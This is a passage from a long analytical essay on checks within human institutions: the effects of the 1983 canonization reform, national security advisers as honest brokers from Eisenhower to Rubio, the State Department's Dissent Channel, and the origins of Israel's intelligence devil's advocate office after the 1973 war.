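Beatifications of confessors rose about sevenfold, from 1.6 a year to 12, and fewer rejections alone could hardly have produced that increase. If the Congregation examined as many causes before the reform as after it, and rejected none afterward, the old procedure would have had to reject about 87% of causes to account for the rise. Molinari's mention of "several" failed causes suggests a far lower rate. The promoter could still have had a large effect, since fear of him may have discouraged some supporters from starting a cause, but most of the rise probably came from examining more causes.

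The promoter's smaller role may also have helped causes move faster. Royo said that causes used to get stuck in "a very tight funnel" because the promoter alone had to study them all. If relators now share that work, more causes can reach a decision each year even if the standard of proof is the same. This change could therefore have raised the number of beatifications without letting through anyone the old promoter would have stopped.

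At the same time, the Church reduced the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one, and the minimum wait after a candidate's death from fifty years to five. Neither rule is in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, but Ciciliot treats both as part of the 1983 reform, as do McCleary and Barro, who single them out as the changes that made the increase possible. The shorter wait made decades of candidates eligible at once, which should have caused a temporary surge. The rate has stayed high for much longer than that would suggest, though a large backlog can take decades to clear.

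John Paul II also wanted more saints. According to Ciciliot, this was a deliberate policy to show that holiness was open to people in every walk of life and to revive Christianity in countries where it had weakened. Officials gave priority to candidates from countries he planned to visit, while finished dossiers from elsewhere could wait for years. He pursued this policy even before he changed the law. In 1982, he canonized Maksymilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who had died only 41 years earlier.

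The main statistical study concerns popes' motives. McCleary and Barro report that their earlier article, *Saints Marching In, 1590–2012* (2016), analyzed the choices of 38 popes across seven world regions and found that popes named more confessors where Catholicism faced stronger competition from Protestantism or from people leaving religion. They interpret this as an effort to keep Catholics in the Church. That may explain why popes wanted more saints, but it cannot isolate the effect of the promoter's reduced role. The reform changed several rules at once in every region, so there is no group of causes in which only the promoter's role changed. The table cannot settle the timing either, because it combines John Paul II's four years under the old law with his 22 under the new one.

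### Whether standards fell

Critics said that naming so many saints devalued the process, and the Vatican found problems in how dioceses handled causes. In February 2008, it issued stricter guidelines for bishops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican toughens rules on sainthood*, Cardinal José Saraiva Martins, who headed the Congregation for the Causes of Saints, called for "greater sobriety and rigor" and said there was confusion in the dioceses. The guidelines also stressed the five-year wait, although Benedict had waived it for one candidate only the week before. The measures were meant to improve the evidence dioceses submitted. Saraiva Martins said the number of causes was still growing.

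A higher rate of canonization could mean that unworthy candidates now get through, or that the old procedure kept out many who deserved to succeed. Unlike a military forecast, a canonization cannot be checked against later events, because no outside fact shows whether a person is in heaven. The Church is also unlikely to announce an error because, as McCleary and Barro note, it treats canonization, unlike beatification, as an act of papal infallibility.

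Even the shorter wait could make the results better or worse. More people who knew the candidate are alive to testify, for or against, but hidden misconduct has less time to come to light. Testing the investigations would be more useful than counting the saints. Historians could compare dossiers from before and after 1983 with letters and archives that became available later, and see which set left out more evidence against the candidates.

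## National security advisers as honest brokers

The Code of 1917 required one official to argue for a candidate for sainthood and another to raise objections, but no law requires that an American president hear both sides argued about a war. Advice on foreign policy comes mainly from departments with interests of their own. The national security advisor, a White House official who does not need Senate approval, organizes that advice. Congress created the National Security Council (NSC), a committee of senior officials that advises the president, in 1947. The law leaves the advisor's job almost undefined, so each president decides whether the advisor should run the debate, join it or replace it with their own advice.

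### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents use disagreements among their officials instead of suppressing them. Officials who favor different policies argue in front of the president, who then chooses. Most of them believe what they argue, so the system relies mainly on sincere dissent.

George set three conditions. The advocates need comparable resources, including information, expertise, analytical staff and standing with the president. The president or someone close to him has to take part and keep the contest fair. The debate also needs enough time, and George acknowledged that crises, when a balanced hearing matters most, also put the system under the most strain.

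George gave the job of running the debate to the national security advisor, whom he called the custodian. *The National Security Advisor and Staff* (Burke 2024) lists the custodian's six tasks: balance the advocates' resources, strengthen the weaker advocates, bring in new people to argue for unpopular options, open new channels of information, arrange independent reviews of assumptions, and watch for breakdowns in the process. To keep the custodian neutral, George ruled out four other roles: advising the president on policy, defending policy in public, guarding the president's political interests, and carrying out decisions.

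George also described nine malfunctions that the custodian should catch:

1. The president and his advisors agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond.
2. The advisors disagree, but their debate leaves out important options.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. The advisors settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisors agree among themselves that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him.
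6. The president depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions.
8. The president hears a negative opinion of a plan but does not ask qualified people to look into it.
9. The president accepts a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how the advisors reached it.

Malfunctions are easier to define than to diagnose. In early November 1950, soon after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, President Harry Truman's advisors feared for General Douglas MacArthur's advancing army. In the best-known account, each of them waited for someone else to warn Truman, which would be the fifth malfunction. But George notes that the Chinese then broke off contact, and that by November 21 Secretary of State Dean Acheson had become fairly optimistic, so some officials may have stayed silent because they had stopped worrying.

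In *Comment*, a critique printed alongside George's article, Destler (1972) objected that George defined the custodian's role carefully but hardly explained how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. George's example, the Eisenhower aide Robert Cutler, seemed to have had far less influence than the role required. Destler also thought that reformers neglected what happens after a decision, and quoted Henry Kissinger's complaint that only outsiders believe a presidential order is consistently carried out. Finally, a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisors, and he will hesitate to overrule a cabinet secretary whose pride is at stake, even if the other side has the better argument.

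George wrote a rejoinder. In his theory, the custodian gets leverage from a president who insists on hearing disagreement. Multiple advocacy therefore depends on a president who wants it, and George later accepted that an advisory system has to suit the president's style. Many presidents have not wanted multiple advocacy. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Memo to a New President*, presidents ignore the ideal structures described in countless studies as soon as they take office.

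### Eisenhower and Project Solarium

President Dwight Eisenhower came closest to what George later recommended. Under Truman, the State and Defense Departments had written most of the NSC's papers, and disagreements often came up only in council meetings. Cutler, a Boston banker, designed a new system in early 1953. Representatives of the departments met as a Planning Board, settled what they could and sent the remaining disagreements to the NSC. The council usually met every week with Eisenhower present, and Cutler led the discussion but did not offer personal advice. Any board member could add a dissent to a paper in his own words, so Cutler could not soften it in a summary.

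Eisenhower took this further in the summer of 1953 with Project Solarium, named after the White House room where the idea arose. He wanted a long-term strategy toward the Soviet Union, so three teams worked in secret at the National War College for about six weeks, each preparing the best case for one strategy. George Kennan, the diplomat who had first set out the policy of containing Soviet expansion, led the team that defended a version of it. Another team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if the Soviets crossed it. The third argued for political, economic and covert pressure to shrink Soviet power.

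All three teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and the NSC on July 16. He asked them to combine the best parts, but they thought their strategies were too different to merge, so the NSC's regular staff took over. The policy Eisenhower approved in October kept containment and relied more heavily on nuclear weapons.

Solarium met all of George's conditions, since the teams had similar resources, the president took part and there was no emergency. But it is weaker evidence that the method changes a president's mind, because Eisenhower may well have preferred containment from the start. If so, the exercise did more to persuade his officials than to inform him.

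Eisenhower's refusal to intervene in Indochina in 1954 is a harder test of honest brokerage. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed air strikes to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, opposed intervention. The debate was vigorous, and Burke and his colleague Fred Greenstein credit honest brokerage with improving the decision. George was more cautious. Ridgway's detailed study seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had decided, and George thought none of the debaters had adequate analysis behind his statements, a problem that fair debate alone could not fix.

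A Senate subcommittee criticized Eisenhower's National Security Council system as slow and prone to bland compromises. The system also could not check decisions that bypassed it. In March 1960, without a Planning Board review, Eisenhower approved the CIA's plan to train Cuban exiles, which grew into the Bay of Pigs invasion.

### Kennedy between the two Cuban crises

Kennedy found this system too bureaucratic and quickly abolished the Planning Board. He preferred to decide in small groups, and often used NSC meetings to record decisions he had already made. A month after the Bay of Pigs, his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, told him he was overloading his calendar and using his staff badly, and asked for a regular time each day to discuss national security. The White House also built the Situation Room, which received cables directly, so the president no longer depended on what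 the departments and the CIA chose to forward.

In October 1962, Kennedy managed the debate over Soviet missiles in Cuba very differently. He stayed away from some meetings of his advisory group, the ExCom, so people would speak more freely. Members questioned one another outside their specialties and paid little attention to rank. Separate groups wrote the cases for an air strike and a blockade, then criticized each other's papers.

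Two of George's students compared Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis against nine principles for leading a problem-solving group. They found that he had violated most of them in 1961 and followed them in 1962. Like Janis, the students knew how both crises had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. The missile crisis is also poor evidence for a neutral national security adviser, because the ExCom recordings show Bundy mostly arguing for his own views. If anyone protected the debate, it was Kennedy and his brother Robert. The improvement did not last. In April 1963, Bundy told Kennedy that the ExCom had not been effective at forward planning outside that one week in October.

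### George Ball and tamed dissent

George Ball, the undersecretary of state who became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, sincerely opposed the war. In October 1964, he finished a 67-page memorandum against escalation and gave it to Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, hoping to persuade them before he approached President Lyndon Johnson. Johnson did not see it until early 1965, when his aide Bill Moyers passed it on. A custodian in Alexander George's sense would have made sure that Johnson read it while he was weighing the first steps. But Bundy favored escalation, and his memos to Johnson sometimes tilted toward the options he preferred.

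Ball later wrote that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not take it for a real split. The label also let colleagues dismiss his objections as a performance, even though he still believed them.

On July 21, 1965, Johnson gave Ball an afternoon session to argue that the United States could not win and should cut its losses. The other advisors rebutted him, and a week later Johnson announced that he would raise American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. McNamara had the Defense Department to work out his plans in detail, while Ball had only a few helpers. Johnson heard Ball's case but did not have it studied as thoroughly as McNamara's plan, an example of George's eighth malfunction.

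Ball might have done worse without the devil's advocate label. George cites a report that when Vice President Hubert Humphrey tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, quotes a memorandum in which John McCone, the CIA director, wrote that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion." Under such a president, a dissenter may have to choose between becoming predictable and losing access. Even a perfect hearing might not have changed Johnson's decision, because he had indicated several times that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam.

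### How the broker can become the captor

A national security adviser acting as an honest broker has most of the powers needed to capture a president's judgment. The adviser helps decide who sees the president, what goes on the agenda and which summary the president reads. If the adviser also favors one policy, the president may hear only weak versions of the alternatives and have no way to tell.

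Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security advisor from 1969, chaired the key interagency committees himself and approved the papers that went to Nixon and the NSC. He ordered 55 policy studies in the administration's first hundred days, but only eight in the first four months of 1970. By then he and Nixon had settled the basic policies and were making more of the important decisions outside the NSC. Kissinger said the studies let him "use the bureaucracy without revealing our purposes." Critics also complained of "straw man" options, which made a paper look balanced when only one choice was serious.

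Kissinger probably did not capture Nixon in the full sense. Nixon wanted foreign policy under White House control, shared Kissinger's taste for secrecy and helped him exclude William Rogers, the secretary of state. But the arrangement left Nixon with fewer people who could tell him when Kissinger was wrong.

Central control also had benefits. Robert McFarlane, a later national security advisor, argued that the opening to China would have leaked and collapsed if Kissinger had used normal channels. A strong advisor can also bring up an option that every department would rather avoid. Kissinger's studies, for example, helped Nixon give up biological weapons. According to Destler, mainly one branch of the army wanted them, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change.

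Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security advisor, had a similar power through summaries. When a committee could not agree, he wrote the report to Carter from his own or his staff's notes. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance objected from the beginning, since Brzezinski was also one of his main rivals on policy.

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied four decisions from Carter's first two years and objected less than George to advocacy by the custodian. When Carter's advisors largely agreed, multiple advocacy did not produce a range of options, and Brzezinski could improve the debate by joining it. Moens blamed the system's collapse on the custodian's disregard for open participation and the free flow of information. By this account, a broker may voice opinions as long as the president still hears the other advisors' views.

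The Iran-Contra affair under Ronald Reagan is the clearest case of an advisor controlling what a president knew. McFarlane devised a secret plan to trade arms to Iran for American hostages. His successor, John Poindexter, let the profits go to rebels in Nicaragua and later testified that he had deliberately kept this from Reagan. The Tower Commission found that the arms sales contradicted the administration's own policy on terrorism and that senior officials had reviewed them too rarely. Reagan's loose management made this easier, since he wanted the hostages freed and seldom asked how his staff worked.

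### Brent Scowcroft

Brent Scowcroft served on the Tower Commission and then became national security advisor to George H. W. Bush, a job he had also held under Gerald Ford. He told Burke that the advisor's first task is to convince the other members of the NSC that the president will hear their views honestly. They will then accept that the advisor has views of his own, if he presents them without disadvantaging theirs.

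Scowcroft met Bush every morning, which could have let the two of them decide things alone. When Bush said he wanted to do something, Scowcroft offered to check with the others first, then called them and asked if they saw a problem. He also brought his deputy, Robert Gates, to the meetings so a second person knew what the president had said. These habits reduced two of the broker's main advantages, private access and sole control of the record.

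Scowcroft advocated a policy after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but he did so in front of people who could answer him. He thought the first NSC meeting had been too ready to accept the invasion, so before the next one he asked Bush to let him break with custom and speak first about what was at stake. Bush offered to speak first himself, but Scowcroft thought that would stifle discussion.

Scowcroft also had easier colleagues than most national security advisers. James Baker, the secretary of state, described a group of experienced peers who trusted one another, and Bush tried to keep everyone informed. It is hard to say how much of the result to credit to Scowcroft's methods.

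### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

Unlike Kissinger's rivals, Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's first national security advisor, had the president's confidence, but she could not make her colleagues respect the process. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, did not take the NSC's deliberations seriously, and Burke faults Bush for failing to rein him in. Destler had warned thirty years earlier of a similar problem, in which a custodian lacked enough leverage.

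Bush faced many objections to invading Iraq. Pfiffner lists doubts from Secretary of State Colin Powell, many army officers, American allies and, in public, Scowcroft and Baker. Rice helped Powell put his case to Bush at a private dinner in August 2002, where Powell urged him to go to the United Nations. Bush did, but the invasion went ahead in March 2003. Powell influenced how Bush went to war more than whether he did. George Tenet, then the CIA director, later wrote that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent.

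A better broker could have put that question on the agenda and asked people outside the pro-war group to test the assumptions. It is much less certain that this would have stopped the invasion. Pfiffner attributes the decision largely to Bush's political will and skill, and many of the war's opponents also believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

Three years later, with the war going badly, Rice's successor, Stephen Hadley, led a review of Iraq strategy. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014) concludes that Hadley improved the process as an honest broker while also promoting new policy ideas, because others saw him as a credible agent of the president. This counts against George's rule that a custodian must not advocate. But the president was ready to reconsider, so the case does not show that an advisor can combine the roles when the president has already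 made up his mind.

### What a few presidencies can prove

Comparative research mostly favors honest brokerage. Burke, drawing on his book *Honest Broker?*, contrasts Eisenhower's decision on Indochina in 1954 with Johnson's escalation in 1965, when brokerage was absent. He also cites two studies, one by Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth of nineteen crises from Truman to Nixon, and one by Patrick Haney of ten crises from Truman to the elder Bush. In both, the decisions with the fewest signs of a defective process were made under Eisenhower.

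These studies overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. George's article and Burke's work both cover the 1954 and 1965 decisions, and Janis helped test a theory close to his own. Hindsight may also have influenced the researchers' judgments. George admitted that his evidence covered only a special class of foreign policy decisions.

Only thirteen people have been president since 1953, and few of them had an advisor who clearly fits the model. Suppose half of all presidencies handle foreign policy well whatever their advisors do. Three presidencies with honest brokers would then all look successful by luck one time in eight. Presidents also choose their advisors, and one who wants to hear disagreement is more likely to appoint someone who will arrange it. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and the elder Bush had run the CIA, so both might have decided well with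 a worse broker.

Comparing decisions by the same president removes some of the differences between cases. Kennedy did better in the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 than in the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and Reagan's process improved after Iran-Contra, when a new national security adviser and his deputy adopted many of the Tower Commission's proposals. But both presidents had just been through a disaster, which would make most people more careful. An unusually bad decision is also likely to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes.

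More disagreement does not always improve decisions. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* (2016) describes the opposite of groupthink, in which advisors hold so many conflicting views that the group cannot act. George's system needs a president who will both listen to the debate and end it.

### The post since 2025

Donald Trump removed his national security advisor, Mike Waltz, in May 2025, after Waltz added a journalist to a Signal group chat in which officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, took over temporarily, and later that month the White House removed dozens of National Security Council staff. *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Trump made the appointment permanent on September 22, 2026. The only person to hold both posts at once before Rubio was Henry Kissinger,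 from 1973 to 1975.

Destler might have seen some merit in Rubio holding both offices. He wanted the secretary of state to lead the president's foreign policy team, and Rubio has the leverage that George's custodian lacked. The arrangement also rules out a rivalry like the one between Kissinger and Rogers. But if the secretary of defense disagrees with the State Department, Rubio is responsible for presenting both sides to Trump while leading one of them. A smaller staff also has fewer people to test the departments' assumptions, though cabinet members can still take their objections directly to Trump.

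In November 1975, President Ford replaced Kissinger as national security adviser with Kissinger's deputy, Scowcroft. Kissinger stayed on as secretary of state, having held both jobs until then.

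## The US State Department's Dissent Channel

A diplomat abroad who thinks a policy is wrong normally reports through an ambassador, who may refuse to send the report. The Dissent Channel lets the diplomat write to the secretary of state without anyone's approval.

### Origins in Vietnam and Cambodia

In April 1970, President Richard Nixon announced that American forces would invade Cambodia. A group of Foreign Service officers, the department's career diplomats, condemned the decision in a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers. The historian Hannah Gurman (2011), in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*, counts 20 signatures, while the journalist Kai Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, gives 50. The letter leaked. Nixon demanded that U. Alexis Johnson, the undersecretary for political affairs, fire the signers, but Johnson put him off.

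*The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (Langbart, 2017) traces the channel directly to management reforms already under way in the department. In February 1971, a new rule allowed officers to submit dissenting statements without penalty, but it did not specify who would receive them. Instructions issued on November 4 stressed that dissent should stay inside the department, at least at first, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer). The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nobody had to act on the messages. In December, Rogers made a policy office responsible for them.

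That November, The New York Times suggested that the department wanted to curb leaks. The channel could serve both purposes, since diplomats who know that someone inside the department will read their dissent have less reason to call a reporter.

### How a message travels

The main rules are in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual. American employees of the department and of USAID, the foreign aid agency, may use the channel, but contractors, retirees and foreign citizens may not. This excludes many of the people who know a country best. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) counted about 50,400 locally employed staff, most of them foreign citizens, compared with 25,000 members of the Foreign and Civil Service.

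A message must concern substantive foreign policy, and the writer should try ordinary channels first. It then goes through four stages:

1. The writer submits a telegram or memorandum. An ambassador who receives one must send it promptly, even if he disagrees with it.
2. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house strategy office, gives copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary, two other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum.
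3. The staff acknowledges the message within two working days.
4. The staff sends a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum must clear it.

The 2011 edition kept the deadline for a reply, according to *Complaint* (2017), a lawsuit by the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records.

The duty to reply requires somebody to work out an answer to the objection. But the Policy Planning Staff also advises the secretary, so it may be defending a policy it helped to make. The deadline is also too long for a crisis. Bird describes an officer in Poland who warned that martial law was coming and never got an answer, because the Polish government imposed it before a reply came.

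### Protection from reprisal

The rules forbid anyone to penalize a writer for dissenting or to mention the dissent unfavorably in a performance evaluation. The department's inspector general investigates complaints, and offenders can lose their jobs. The senior officials who receive a message know who wrote it, but they are not allowed to share the name.

In the channel's first decade, these protections often failed. Thomas Boyatt, who directed the office for Cyprus, criticized Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy there in 1974 and lost his post within days. Five months later, he received only an acknowledgment of his criticism. He became an ambassador only after Kissinger had left.

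Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, reported that Communists did not control the country's unions. His embassy disagreed and held up his reports. In 1977, he sent as many as a dozen messages through the Dissent Channel. He received the lowest performance rating of his career, a new ambassador asked for his transfer, and he retired at the end of the year.

In 1978, the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that the embassy had penalized Purcell for using the channel and ordered the poor ratings removed from his file, but the ruling came too late to save his career. The board did not reprimand the two ambassadors, because they were political appointees with no career files to put a reprimand in.

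Dissenters also have to trust the people who run the channel. In 2018, the National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* relayed a report that two officials in charge of the channel had sidelined a civil servant whom they suspected of disloyalty to President Donald Trump. Such treatment can discourage dissent even if no dissenter is punished. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent channels at six agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found that many federal employees feared retaliation and thought the channels were a waste of time.

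### The best-known messages

The message usually called the first dissent message predates the formal channel. In March 1971, Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. In April, staff at the American consulate in Dacca sent a telegram accusing their own government of failing to denounce the killings, and the consul general, Archer Blood, supported them. The Congressional Research Service counts Blood and 20 of his staff as dissenters, while Berndt and Holzer mention only seven staff. Nixon did not change his policy, and his administration recalled Blood to Washington.

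The Foreign Service Journal (2017) explains that Blood did not know that Kissinger, then the national security advisor, was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China. The diplomats knew far more than the White House about what was happening in Dacca, but they could not respond to the argument about China because they had never heard it. The channel ensures that someone reads a dissent, but it does not give the writers access to secret plans.

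The Congressional Research Service identifies one public message that seems to have affected policy, a leaked 1992 dissent that urged a change of policy on the war in Bosnia. Some people credit it with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. The link is weak, because three years passed between the two, and the Srebrenica massacre and NATO's air campaign in 1995 are more obvious causes.

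Later messages had many more signatures. In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Barack Obama did not change his policy. In January 2017, nearly 1,000 employees reportedly signed an objection to President Donald Trump's order barring travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the objectors should "get with the program" or go. Federal courts soon blocked the order in response to lawsuits, not the memo.

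Both messages leaked. Staff had circulated the travel-ban memo electronically to collect signatures, which made it almost impossible to keep confidential. A long list of names also adds less information than it seems to, because many signers had no special knowledge of the threat cited to justify the order. Consular officers, however, did know how the government screened visa applicants.

The Kabul embassy's message of July 13, 2021 came from people with direct knowledge. The Wall Street Journal reported that 23 American staff had signed it. They warned that Kabul could fall soon after American troops left on August 31, and urged the department to begin evacuation flights by August 1. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message, and on July 14 the government announced flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans. The announcement must have taken more than a day to prepare, so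 the message could not have caused it.

Kabul fell on August 15, 23 working days after the embassy sent its warning. A reply at the normal deadline would have arrived after the collapse. Blinken later told senators that he had factored what he read and heard into his actions, but the evacuation was still chaotic. The embassy was right about the danger but overestimated the time left. Its recommendations might have got more people out, but nobody knows how many flights the department could have arranged in a month.

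In 2023, a House committee subpoenaed the message. The department argued that disclosure would discourage future writers, then let committee members read a copy with the signers' names removed.

Employees sent at least three dissent messages about the war in Gaza within weeks of Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Axios reported that 100 employees of the department and USAID had signed one of them, a five-page memo that called for a ceasefire and accused President Joe Biden of spreading misinformation about the war. Blinken wrote to staff in November that the department was listening. In December, the United States vetoed a United Nations resolution demanding a ceasefire, and it kept supplying Israel with arms. Biden withheld one shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024, but he was also under pressure from voters and members of Congress.

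### How often diplomats use it

Berndt and Holzer report that the department's retired files hold 404 messages, and that staff sent almost nine a year on average from 1972 to 2017. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) published annual counts for 1994 to 2010:

| Years | Messages in each year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 9, 6, 6, 9, 8, 5, 2 | 6.4 |
| 2001–2008 | 11, 1, 7, 6, 6, 4, 4, 1 | 5.0 |
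| 2009–2010 | 7, 14 | 10.5 |

The journal also reports 75 messages during Jimmy Carter's four years as president, about 19 a year, and 84 during the next twelve years under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, about 7 a year. The record year was 1977, with 28, 30 or 33 messages depending on the source. Bird says that Carter's administration encouraged dissent, but Purcell alone may have written more than a third of that year's messages, and he wrote them because his embassy was blocking his reports.

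A low count of dissent messages can mean that staff are afraid to use the channel or that they don't need it. In 1984, the chair of the Open Forum, John Reinertson, blamed fear for the decline in messages under Reagan. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system, replied that diplomats might be getting their views across in other ways. Rule changes also affect the count, since about 50 of the first 200 messages concerned general topics such as housing allowances, and the 1998 rules excluded personnel and management complaints.

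### Influence and containment

Of the four steps a check must complete, the channel mainly helps with the third, getting an objection to the decision-maker. Even its success at that step depends on who is secretary. In 1984, a group within the Open Forum charged that neither the secretary nor the undersecretary ever saw the messages, whereas Blinken said in 2021 that he read and answered every one. Often, the secretary is also not the decision-maker. Dissenters from Obama's Syria policy and Trump's travel order would have had to persuade a president, and the rules do not provide for sending messages to the White House.

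In Bird's examples, the fourth step sometimes worked on smaller matters. After an officer in Panama warned that a highway was dangerous, the department put up signs for American travelers. In 1984, an objection from Geneva led to a partial exception to a rule against voting for any new United Nations spending.

In the most impressive case, during the Carter administration, junior officers at the American mission to the United Nations opposed a vote to let the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's ousted Communist regime, keep the country's seat. Their message changed Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's mind. The department's East Asia bureau then persuaded him to return to the original policy, because it feared offending friendly governments in the region and rewarding Vietnam's invasion. Although the dissenters lost, their message did as much as a check can do, because Vance heard both sides and seriously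 reconsidered.

Gurman, writing in The Foreign Service Journal, is much more critical. She argues that the channel has had little effect on foreign policy in 40 years. In her view, this failure is part of its success, because the channel quelled internal dissent in a way the public could support and let Nixon and later presidents present themselves as open to criticism. The Open Forum group made a similar complaint in 1984, when it said the channel was widely seen as a way to vent pressure. Johnson's treatment of George Ball had the same effect on a smaller scale.

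In July 1972, Alexander Peaslee, a diplomat in Halifax, Canada, wrote through the Dissent Channel about the American government's responsibility for the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. The State Department replied that senior officials had seen his messages and that the messages would stay restricted because the channel was for internal views. The National Security Archive later published the reply.

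The Dissent Channel has done a poor job of keeping protest inside the State Department in recent decades. The Syria, travel-ban, Kabul and Gaza messages all reached the press, and three of the diplomats who used the channel to oppose the Iraq war also resigned. A leak may give a message more influence than the channel does, but also make the next secretary warier of dissenters.

Berndt and Holzer write that dissent messages have prompted policy reviews, changed timetables and shaped how leaders thought about a problem years later. Both have worked for the department, and Holzer helped run the channel. Outsiders cannot check their claims because the recent messages they have in mind are still classified. The public cases, on the other hand, tend to understate the channel's influence, because staff are most likely to leak messages about bitter disputes in which a president has already committed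 himself. A message that quietly changes a visa rule may stay secret for decades. The channel probably does more than the famous cases suggest, but there is little sign that it has changed a major policy.

The channel's value as a record is easier to establish. The department withheld about 530 documents from the National Security Archive until Congress limited the department's grounds for secrecy in 2016 and the Archive sued in 2017. The released messages include warnings about mass killings in Burundi and a protest against recognizing the Guatemalan dictator Efraín Ríos Montt. Historians can now see what officials knew and how the department answered them. Releasing the messages later can't change the original decision, but officials may write replies more carefully if they expect historians to read them.

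### The channel since 2025

The channel still formally exists. *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of the State Department's manual as it stood in April 2026, says that embassy staff may use it "without fear of pressure or penalty." The law also gives members of the Foreign Service a right to submit views through a separate dissent channel, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site. Only Congress can repeal that right, even if a secretary rewrites the manual.

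The status of the offices that support the channel is less certain. In April 2025, the State Department replaced the descriptions of the Policy Planning Staff, the Open Forum and the Grievance Board in another chapter of the manual, *Office of the Secretary of State*, with a note that they were under review. The notes were still there in May 2026. Most of the chapter's other entries had the same note, so the change looks like part of a wider reorganization rather than an attack on dissent. Staff still have less information about who handles their messages and who would protect them.

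The Trump administration also stripped the diplomats' union of its bargaining rights in 2025. A federal judge restored them in mid-May, but the union was still fighting the case that summer, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025).

The administration's dismantling of USAID prompted another large protest. In March 2025, Reuters reported that more than 700 diplomats and aid workers had signed a message for the Dissent Channel, warning that the cuts would leave openings for China and Russia. USAID closed as an independent agency on July 1.

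Marco Rubio, the secretary of state who received that protest, is now also the national security advisor. A diplomat who persuades him reaches the official who organizes the president's advice, but if he rejects the message, there is no separate national security advisor who might take it to the president.

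## Israel's devil's advocate office and the attack of October 2023

The Dissent Channel depends on a diplomat deciding to object, but Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, known by its Hebrew acronym Aman, has a department whose regular job is to do so. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, a Talmudic phrase meaning that the opposite is more likely. In September 2023, the department's head told Israel's leaders that Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. On October 7, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages.

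### The failure of 1973

Aman set up the department after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on October 6, 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Until that morning, Aman had considered war unlikely because it assumed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it could neutralize Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis still call this assumption "the conception."

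The assumption was reasonable at first. In *בין שני כישלונות*, a comparison of the failures of 1973 and 2023, Uri Bar-Joseph (2025) writes that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had supported it. But in October 1972, President Anwar Sadat told his generals that Egypt would go to war without waiting for more weapons, and the Mossad obtained a record of the meeting. Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, and its leading expert on Egypt, Yona Bandman, refused to accept that Egypt would fight without the aircraft it needed.

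In April 1973, Mossad sources warned of an attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed it because Syria wanted stronger air defenses first, and when May passed without an attack, Aman became more confident in its belief. That autumn, its analysts interpreted the Egyptian buildup on the Suez Canal as an exercise. They attributed some signs that did not fit an exercise to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack.

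Aman had dissenters. Several branch heads thought the evidence pointed to war, and one of Bandman's subordinates spent a week trying to say so in every meeting he could. But the ministers who set policy heard only Zeira's view. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira also delayed an intercepted message that Egypt and Syria had told Moscow they were going to war. He let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working, though he had refused to have them switched on.

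This was a clear case of capture. Zeira apparently believed his own forecast, but he misled the government about the evidence behind it. An advisor can therefore believe a mistaken conclusion and still deceive people about how well he has checked it.

### The reforms after the war

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission objected to relying on a single body for the national estimate and recommended that several other bodies write their own estimates. The army's regional commands, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry took on this work, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, later had its own analysts.

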